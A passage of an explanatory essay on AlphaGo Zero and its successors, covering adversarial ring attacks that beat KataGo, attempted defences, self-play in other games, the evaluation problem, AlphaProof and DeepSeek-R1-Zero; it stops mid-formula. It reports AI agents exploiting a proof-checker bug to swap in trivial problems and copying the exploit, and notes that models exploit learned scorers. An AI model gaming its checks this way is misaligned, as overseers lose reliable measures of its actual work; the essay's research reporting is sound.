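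People also chose the network design, which came from image recognition. Silver and colleagues retuned the search settings with the three-day network before starting the 40-day run, so that run benefited from earlier training even though it began with random parameters. But they left out a rule, used by all previous programs, that forbids a player to fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn for itself that filling them is usually a terrible move.

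The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the paper's claim that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He describes an agent's cognition as a function of its built-in algorithms, ways of representing the world and knowledge, together with its experience. In a true blank slate, the built-in representations and knowledge would be zero and the algorithms close to zero. AlphaGo Zero had built-in forms of all three. Its programmers wrote the tree search, so it did not have to discover the idea of looking ahead through training. They also chose convolutional layers, which apply the same calculation at every point of the board and so recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. When DeepMind moved on to chess, where rotating the board does not give an equivalent position, people removed the step that used the board's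 symmetry.

Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, and had no tree search. He suspects it would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero shows "the power of building in the right stuff". He has no experiment to support the guess about the Atari system. But AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 points without search, which suggests he is right about how much the tree search contributes.

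He was less successful when he predicted that a single system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than the separate systems had. DeepMind's MuZero later learned Atari games, Go, chess and shogi with a single design. Tree search was still built in, but it used a learned model instead of the games' rules.

"Tabula rasa" and the paper's title were therefore both overstatements. The paper's more careful claim is that a program can reach superhuman strength with no human examples or guidance and "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". This is reasonably accurate if board shape and symmetry count as part of the rules. But the claim concerns knowledge of Go, and every part of the design also relied on people's knowledge of how to build a program that learns Go.

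### Better than people, by inference

The 2017 paper reports no games between AlphaGo Zero and a human. The evidence that it is stronger than any human is that it beat Master, which had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. Elo ratings also support this conclusion. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, says that no human has had a rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 1,285 points higher, a gap that would give the best human about one win in 1,600 games.

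That figure is rough because human ratings and DeepMind's come from different pools of players. DeepMind tied its scale to the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings from games among its own programs came out unrealistically high. Still, the best players did not think the contest was close. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, who lost to Master, as saying "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

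This inference assumes that if AlphaGo Zero beats Master and Master beats people, then AlphaGo Zero beats people. The assumption works well when everyone is trying to play good Go. Beheim goes further and says that humans will lose every match against such programs, which is no longer true.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo is an open-source program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, with some additions to speed up training. Its developer, David Wu, also gave it hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. Professionals have used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019.

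Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to find positions that KataGo misjudges. They trained a new network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker played all its games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because ordinary self-play would have taught it to play good Go instead of exploiting KataGo's mistakes. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and then later ones, with increasing amounts of search.

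The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker secured one corner, scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too, which ended the game. A human referee would have called the scattered stones dead, but under Tromp–Taylor scoring they counted, so the empty points around them no longer counted as KataGo's territory. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

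Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, exposed a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when the group can no longer be saved.

More search helps, but not enough. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, which are roughly the same as simulations:

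| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| no search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but KataGo is far beyond human strength at all three levels of search. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The search does badly here because the network rates the ring as safe, which leaves few simulations for the moves that would capture it.

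The attacker is a poor player, and amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train its victim, KataGo.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

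Nobody outside DeepMind could run the same test on AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind never released it, but similar programs have proved vulnerable. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a public program that volunteers modelled on the AlphaGo Zero paper, while it was using 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits. AlphaGo Zero very probably had similar weaknesses.

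### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. For the first, they ran nine rounds of training a new attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch, replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that convolution might lead KataGo to learn a local way to judge whether a group is alive, which fails on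 big rings.

New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

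In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return, but that capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network had an input marking the forbidden moves.

By the end of the arms race, its defences let KataGo reliably beat every attacker from earlier rounds when it used enough search. More search also reduced the separately trained attacker's win rate, from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

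The transformer result is the most informative because it makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against itself. If neither side can attack a large ring effectively, neither loses by building one, and the network can learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails elsewhere. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls far short of that. Self-play is still only the leading suspected cause, since nobody has trained a comparable program by another method and shown that it is safe from this attack.

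### What "superhuman" can still mean

KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it would beat any professional who simply tried to play good Go. Elo ratings measure this kind of strength, but no set of ratings fits the results of these experiments. The attacker's 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo. Amateurs who beat the attacker would have to be rated higher still, yet KataGo easily beats them.

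Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. None of the programs they tested met this standard. KataGo also fails Yudkowsky's standard for superintelligence within Go, which is that it should not make errors a person can predict. Pelrine could predict KataGo's error and cause it in nine games out of ten.

The contest was arguably somewhat unfair, because the researchers froze KataGo and it couldn't learn from its losses. A person who lost a huge ring of stones twice would start to watch for it. But when Wu retrained KataGo, it learned to handle the rings it had practised on without learning the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation. To a human eye, the rings in the later attacks hardly differ from the original.

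The weakness also went unnoticed for years. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before them, although professionals had been studying with KataGo since 2019. A program that deliberately searched for weaknesses found it after a very high rating and years of expert use had not revealed it. Such a weakness should have been easy to avoid in Go, since an attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn and self-play is supposed to punish mistakes.

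### What people learned from the programs

Outside such traps, the programs' judgement is good enough for professionals to learn from. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to assess over 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They found that players' decisions became significantly better after such programs arrived. Players also made more moves that were new to the recorded games, and these tended to be better ones.

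Using a program to measure how much human players have improved is awkward, because players who copy the program's preferred moves will score higher. Players do copy programs, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. But imitating a much stronger player is also a good way to improve, at least in the kinds of position that the program handles well.

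*Computers and chess masters* summarises a natural experiment in South Korea that gives better evidence that the programs caused the change. Go players serving in the army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

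The programs changed the openings less than one might expect. Beheim examined more than 118,000 games from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018 and then went back to changing at its earlier pace, and no major new family of openings appeared. Japanese players had changed the opening far more in the early twentieth century. These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because a game can begin with two familiar moves and still contain a new one later.

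Professionals may also have become more willing to leave fights unresolved. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's predictions of who would finally own each point to measure how strongly the fate of each group and disputed area depended on the others. This "tension" was higher in professional games after 2016 than before, and closer to that of games between strong programs. The title is too strong, however, because the rise began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues link that date to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those played at the level of strong amateurs, and it is not obvious why professionals would have learned from them.

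In all these studies, players worked out for themselves what to take from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them directly. For any position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, **z**. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse alternative, and looked for a list of weights **v** such that

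**v** · **z**<sub>preferred</sub> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>worse</sub>

at each step along the two lines. Among the solutions, they chose one with small weights, most of them zero. Such a **v** is a candidate for a concept, something that increases when AlphaZero's plan goes well.

Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where a concept applied, and trained it on some of those positions. They discarded the concept if this didn't improve its play on the others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped concepts that were easier to describe using patterns from human games than using patterns from AlphaZero's games.

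Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, which were never named or explained to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

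Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it at once. The pawn move weakens the Black king's position just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Grandmasters know each of these ideas separately, but one called the plans behind this concept "not natural".

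Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The study had four players and no control group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They also find it hard to put the concepts into words, so a grandmaster who solved more puzzles may have picked up AlphaZero's habits without being able to explain the concept behind them.

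## Which features of Go made self-teaching possible?

Go suits a self-taught program unusually well. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in the 2017 paper that their method is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and with perfect information, both players see the whole position. Go also has advantages that are easy to overlook because most board games share them. DeepMind's later game programs lacked some of these advantages, so their results help to show which ones the method needs.

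### What each feature does for learning

- **An exact and cheap simulator.** The rules determine the position after every move, and a computer can apply them almost instantly. AlphaGo Zero used them both to look ahead and to play its training games.
- **A final result scored without error.** Training pulls the network's values towards the result of each game, so the values can only be as good as the scoring.
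- **A well-matched opponent.** A copy of the program is always about as strong as the program itself.
- **Full information.** Everything that affects the result is on the board or in the record of earlier moves, so the network can learn one value for each position.
- **A fixed set of moves.** A player never has more than 362 options, so the policy can be a simple list, and even random play soon tries every kind of move.

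Counting territory reliably determines the winner no matter how strong the players are, but a human judge's mistakes matter more as the player improves. For instance, a program trained on the commentators' initial judgment of Move 37 would have learned not to play it.

Random scoring errors do less harm. Suppose a new version wins 58% of its games against the old one, but the scorer names the wrong winner in a random 20% of games. The new version then appears to win

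0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8%

Its lead over an even score shrinks from 8 points to 4.8, so detecting it is still possible but takes about 2.8 times as many games. But if the scorer always undervalues the same kind of move, extra games only teach the program to avoid that kind of move.

The benefit of a matched opponent can also be put in numbers. If the learner wins with probability *p*, the result of a game carries

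−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the players are equal and about 0.08 bits when the learner wins one game in a hundred.

### Chess and shogi with the same method

Go's rules also happen to suit convolutional networks, because they are the same everywhere on the board, depend on neighbouring points, and still hold if the board is rotated. Chess has none of these properties, since pawns move only forwards, castling differs on the two sides, and a queen can cross the board in one move. Chess games can also end in a draw.

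*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method depended on features specific to Go. Its program, AlphaZero, predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning, which allows for draws. It does not use symmetry. It always plays with the latest network, dropping AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network first win 55% of games against the previous best. The settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves.

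AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day run) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The chess result may slightly overstate AlphaZero's strength, because each move got exactly one minute and Stockfish normally varies the time it spends on each move. Even so, AlphaZero lost no games, though it examined only about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

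AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. Generating those games would have taken one chip more than two years. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so although the method worked for more games than AlphaGo Zero's, each trained program could still play only one.

### Planning without the rules

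*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces the rules in AlphaZero's search with a neural network. The network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. It also predicts a policy and a value for each hidden state.

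Training only compares the network's predictions for the next five moves with the search's policies, the rewards and the results from MuZero's games, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board. The search can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, but the network soon learns to give illegal moves very little probability because they never occur in its training games.

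MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go, with a smaller network. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the true rules even in searches of 10 seconds, about 100 times longer than those used in training. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In the median game, it outscored random play by about 20 times as much as a human tester did.

Most of these video games have no learning opponent, so an evenly matched opponent isn't essential either. Points scored during the game can partly replace one by rewarding small improvements. MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753. A player has to get past several hazards to reach a key before scoring anything, so nearly all early attempts look equally bad.

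For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. For each Atari game, it used only 40 TPUs for 12 hours, but also 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at normal speed. MuZero could plan without the rules, but it still needed the game software to practise, because the software determined what happened after each real move and who had won.

### When random play leads nowhere

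StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only what their own units can see. There are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step, and a game can involve thousands of actions before anyone wins. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program trained to play the game.

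AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. To see how much these helped, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, using the human games in different ways:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

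The version without human games was weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer player, which is meant for beginners and is rated 418 on this scale. AlphaStar became much stronger when training kept pulling it back towards human strategies than when it only started from human play.

Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft before it can discover that they are useful. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a summary for general readers, says there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

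That may be too strong a claim about complex games in general. Vinyals and colleagues also discuss OpenAI Five, which trained by self-play and beat professionals at the team game Dota 2. OpenAI simplified some of the rules and hand-designed rewards for progress during the game, so people still supplied knowledge of the game, though not as recorded games.

In StarCraft, training against an evenly matched opponent caused a different problem, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar therefore trained in a "league" against current and past versions of itself and against "exploiters", programs designed to find its weaknesses. In smaller experiments, adding exploiters raised the main program's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

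The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. Around 180 people were at its level or better, so it was not superhuman. Its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and the test did not measure whether someone could learn to exploit it over repeated games. Training took 44 days, with 12 programs using 32 TPUs each and a total of 192,000 matches running at once.

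### Hidden cards

StarCraft differs from Go in so many ways that it is impossible to tell from AlphaStar which difference made human games necessary. Hidden information alone did not make them necessary, because a program called Student of Games learned poker, which also has hidden information, without human games.

Hidden information causes a problem for AlphaZero's kind of search. Observant opponents will always fold to a poker player who bets only with good cards. The value of betting with good cards therefore depends on how often the player also bets with bad ones. A poker position has no single value until one knows which hands each player would have played the same way.

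In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) handle hidden information by giving the network everything that both players can see, plus a probability for each hand that each player might hold. In Texas hold'em, a player has two private cards, so there are at most 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. The network returns a value for each one.

The search then calculates each action's regret, which is how much better the action would have done than the current policy, added up over many rounds. The next policy never picks actions with negative regret and chooses among the others in proportion to their regrets. If betting has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the program bets 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. Between these rounds, the search adds promising new positions to its tree.

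The policy's average over all the rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who uses such a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average if they take both seats equally often. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee also depends on the network's values being reasonably accurate, and it means much less in games with more than two players.

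Student of Games beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em poker, by an average of 0.7 chips per hand, with the larger compulsory bet set at 100 chips. It also won 55% of its games against the best program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive across London. Student of Games ran 400 simulations per search in those games, compared with its opponent's 10 million.

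Student of Games won only two of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, despite running twice as many simulations and using a similar amount of computing in training. That suggests a gap of about 900 Elo points. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the program's search is less efficient when no information is hidden, because it is designed to handle games with hidden information too.

Schmid and colleagues also had to simplify poker. A player can choose from about 20,000 actions, mostly different sizes of bet, and they cut these to four or five for training. Listing every possible hand is practical in poker, but they note that the equivalent would take too much computation in some other games. In diplomacy, it would be nearly impossible to list everything the other side might privately know.

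### What millions of trials would cost elsewhere

All four programs could practice easily in software, and the game determined their results exactly. This doesn't prove that self-teaching requires both features, but the four programs offer no evidence about self-teaching without them.

AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. If each game were a laboratory experiment that took a day, and each had to wait for the one before, the same number would take

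4,900,000 / 365.25 ≈ 13,400 years

Many laboratories could work at the same time, but only up to a point. AlphaGo Zero played in rounds of 25,000 games, so 4.9 million games made 196 rounds, and later rounds benefited from what the network had learned in earlier ones. If a laboratory programme followed the same pattern, it would take:

| | One-day experiments | Six-month trials |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13,400 years | 2.45 million years |
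| 25,000 at a time | 196 days | 98 years |

At $1,000 each, the experiments would cost $4.9 billion. Larger rounds would mean fewer than 196 of them and less waiting, and AlphaZero did not divide its training into rounds. But a learner that needs some results to choose its next experiments must always wait for those results, however many laboratories it has.

Simulation can save more. If a simulator replaced 99.9% of the experiments, only 4,900 would remain, and 100 laboratories could finish them in 49 days. But the simulator has to be accurate, because a learner that practises millions of times in a faulty one will tend to find designs that work only because of the faults.

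Reusing old trials also helps. A version of MuZero used its latest network to search its earlier games again for better moves to learn from. It played each Atari game only one hundredth as much as the full version, but its median score was still more than a third as high. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials further, as the human games did for AlphaStar. The figure of 13,400 years therefore applies to a learner that starts from nothing and needs as many trials as AlphaGo Zero, whereas a good chemist starts with prior knowledge and needs fewer trials.

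### Go's features in other fields

The same features are much less common outside games:

| Field | Exact, cheap simulator | Scorer that stays correct | Matched opponent | Full information | Fixed set of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes: the rules give every next position | Yes: the rules decide who won | Yes: a copy of the program | Yes: both players see the board | Yes: at most 362 |
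| Formal proof | Yes: software applies each step | Yes: a proof checker tests every step | No: problems don't get harder as the learner improves | Yes: the assumptions and goal are written out | Partly: the rules of logic are fixed, but a step can introduce any expression |
| Software | Mostly: code runs quickly, but its users are hard to simulate | Partly: tests cover only the cases someone thought of | Partly: attackers and defenders can train together, but most tasks have no opponent | Partly: the code is visible, but users' wishes may not be | No: a programmer can write any text |
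| Drug discovery | No: no simulator predicts a whole body's response precisely | Partly: good trials measure real effects, but slowly and with chance errors | No: a disease does not adjust to the learner's skill | No: doctors cannot measure everything in a patient | No: chemists can always design new molecules |
| Musical composition | Partly: a computer can play a score but not reproduce an audience | No: listeners disagree and may misjudge new styles | Partly: a copy can write a rival piece, but someone must choose the winner | Partly: the score is visible, but listeners' tastes are not | Partly: a piano has 88 keys, but timing and sound vary without limit |
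| Politics | No: nobody can rerun a country's history | No: people disagree about which results are good | Partly: rivals exist, but their skill need not match the learner's | No: rivals conceal their plans | No: people can invent new laws and alliances |

The features are not equally important, so counting the "yes" entries would be misleading. Politics and poker both involve hidden information, and Student of Games handled this in poker. Politics also lacks an agreed scorer, and no program discussed here has succeeded without one. Elections produce an exact count, but training on it would teach a system to win votes rather than to govern well.

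Formal proof comes closest to Go, but it has no automatic supply of problems at the right level, so a system such as AlphaProof must get them another way. In drug discovery, a well-run trial can show that a drug works even if no chemist understands why, so trials remain a sound test when the designer is superhuman. However, each trial takes months or years.

### The evaluation problem

A superintelligence has to be better than people in nearly all fields, so training one by trial and error would seem to need a way to score general ability. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of one the "Evaluation Problem". They warn that AI improvement may stall or degenerate without frequent numerical feedback that covers general intelligence and stays reliable above the human level.

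None of the obvious ways to score a system's work is fast, reliable and general. The rules of Go give a fast and reliable result, but only for Go. Human experts can judge many kinds of work, but they are slow and become less reliable once the work is better than their own. Combining the exact scorers from Go, mathematics and other suitable fields would still leave out music and politics. A system could also do well on all of these tests without being good at anything else.

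Intense training also tends to expose mistakes in a scorer, and even a proof checker can be undermined by faults in the software around it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

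One proposed answer is to have AI systems create new tests automatically. Genewein and colleagues mention several ways to do this:

- **Contests between AI systems.** These have a clear winner at any level of skill. But the result is relative, and KataGo's losses to a weak attacker show how much a high rating can hide.
- **Compression of large bodies of data.** A system that predicts data well can store it in a smaller file, and anyone can measure the file and check that it restores the original. A smaller file may reflect better guesses about punctuation as easily as better science, however.
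- **Systems that set problems for other systems.** Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is hard, so a weak setter can test a strong solver. Few fields have problems that are so much easier to set and check than to solve.

Genewein and colleagues do not know how to turn such methods into a finite, practical set of tests that would measure general ability rather than ability at the tasks in the set.

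The other answer is to choose a measurable goal with no upper limit, such as scientific progress, that a system could keep advancing only if it had general intelligence. This avoids having to list every skill in advance, but the feedback is sparse and noisy. It may take years to test a theory, and a system that makes thousands of choices along the way gets little information about which ones helped. AlphaGo Zero also had to learn from one result per game, but it played 4.9 million games in three days.

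## How well does self-teaching work in mathematics, code and language?

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. Researchers have greatly improved AI systems by using such checks to train them through trial and error. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters, AlphaProof, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the self-play language models that followed all started from human text, human proofs or both. The "zero" in some of their names means only that a later stage of training used no worked human solutions, or no human problems.

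### AlphaProof: theorem proving as a game for one

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe it as playing a kind of single-player game. The position consists of the facts available so far and the goals that still need proof. A move is a tactic, a short command that Lean carries out or rejects. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

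AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for each tactic, or proof step, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" can use one tactic to add "P and Q" to the available facts and a second to split the goal into Q and P, each of which needs one more tactic. This proof scores −3 although it contains four tactics. The scoring encourages even splits, because two subgoals of five steps each lower the score by five, while subgoals of nine steps and one step lower it by nine.

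A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input and returns a policy and a value that predicts how many more tactics the proof needs. The policy can't list a probability for every move, as AlphaGo Zero's did, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. Instead, the network generates a few suggestions, then more at positions the search visits often.

The search chooses among these tactics with nearly the same *Q* + *U* rule as AlphaGo Zero, but with

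*Q* = *γ*<sup>*T* − 1</sup>

where *T* is the estimated number of tactics left, including this one, and *γ* is a number below 1. If *γ* were 0.9, a tactic expected to finish the proof would score 1, and one expected to begin a ten-step proof would score 0.39. After a split, every subgoal needs a proof, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest. AlphaProof also never has to commit to a move, because no opponent is waiting. It keeps growing one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

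### Eighty million practice problems

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different statements to practise on, and people have written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced about 80 million translations, with many versions of each problem. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly. The mistranslations were still useful because AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove them.

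A scheduler kept the difficulty of the problems suited to AlphaProof's ability, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go. It favoured statements that AlphaProof had not tried yet or had solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after repeated failures. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days.

Before that run, the network had learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It had then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean. Even during RL, a tenth of its training examples came from Mathlib. The rest came from its own successful proofs and disproofs.

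### Training on a single problem

AlphaGo Zero had finished learning before it sat down to a match. AlphaProof can go on learning during an exam. Given a problem it can't solve by search, it uses Gemini to generate hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then runs its training loop on the variants and the original together. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL, and compare it with ordinary search on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

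| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first and solves about twice as many problems or slightly fewer, but the additional problems include some of the hardest.

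At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the combined score was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

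AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time RL for each of its three problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. It also had help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean by hand, and from Gemini, which supplied 500 candidate answers when a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong candidates, and quickly eliminated 98% or 99% of them on two problems but only 7% on the hardest.

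Part by part, the two programs compare as follows:

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random parameters | human text, code and proofs |
| Environment | the rules of Go | Lean |
| Moves | at most 362 | any tactic the network can write |
| Value | who will win | how many steps remain |
| Search | a limited search before each move | one search for the whole proof |
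| Source of suitable challenges | a copy of itself | translated problems and variants |
| Learns from | wins and losses | successful proofs and disproofs only |
| Level reached | far above any human | an IMO silver medal, with AlphaGeometry 2 and extra time |

Other programs soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. It also lists AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, which each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. By autumn 2026, AI systems were settling famous research problems such as Navier–Stokes.

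### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: checking only the answer

Most mathematical writing is not in Lean, and a simpler method avoids the need to translate it. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its pretrained language model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, problems with known answers and let it reason in ordinary language. A program checked only the final answer, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. A score computed by such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was given no worked human solutions at this stage. The researchers also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such scorers.

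For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and training compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

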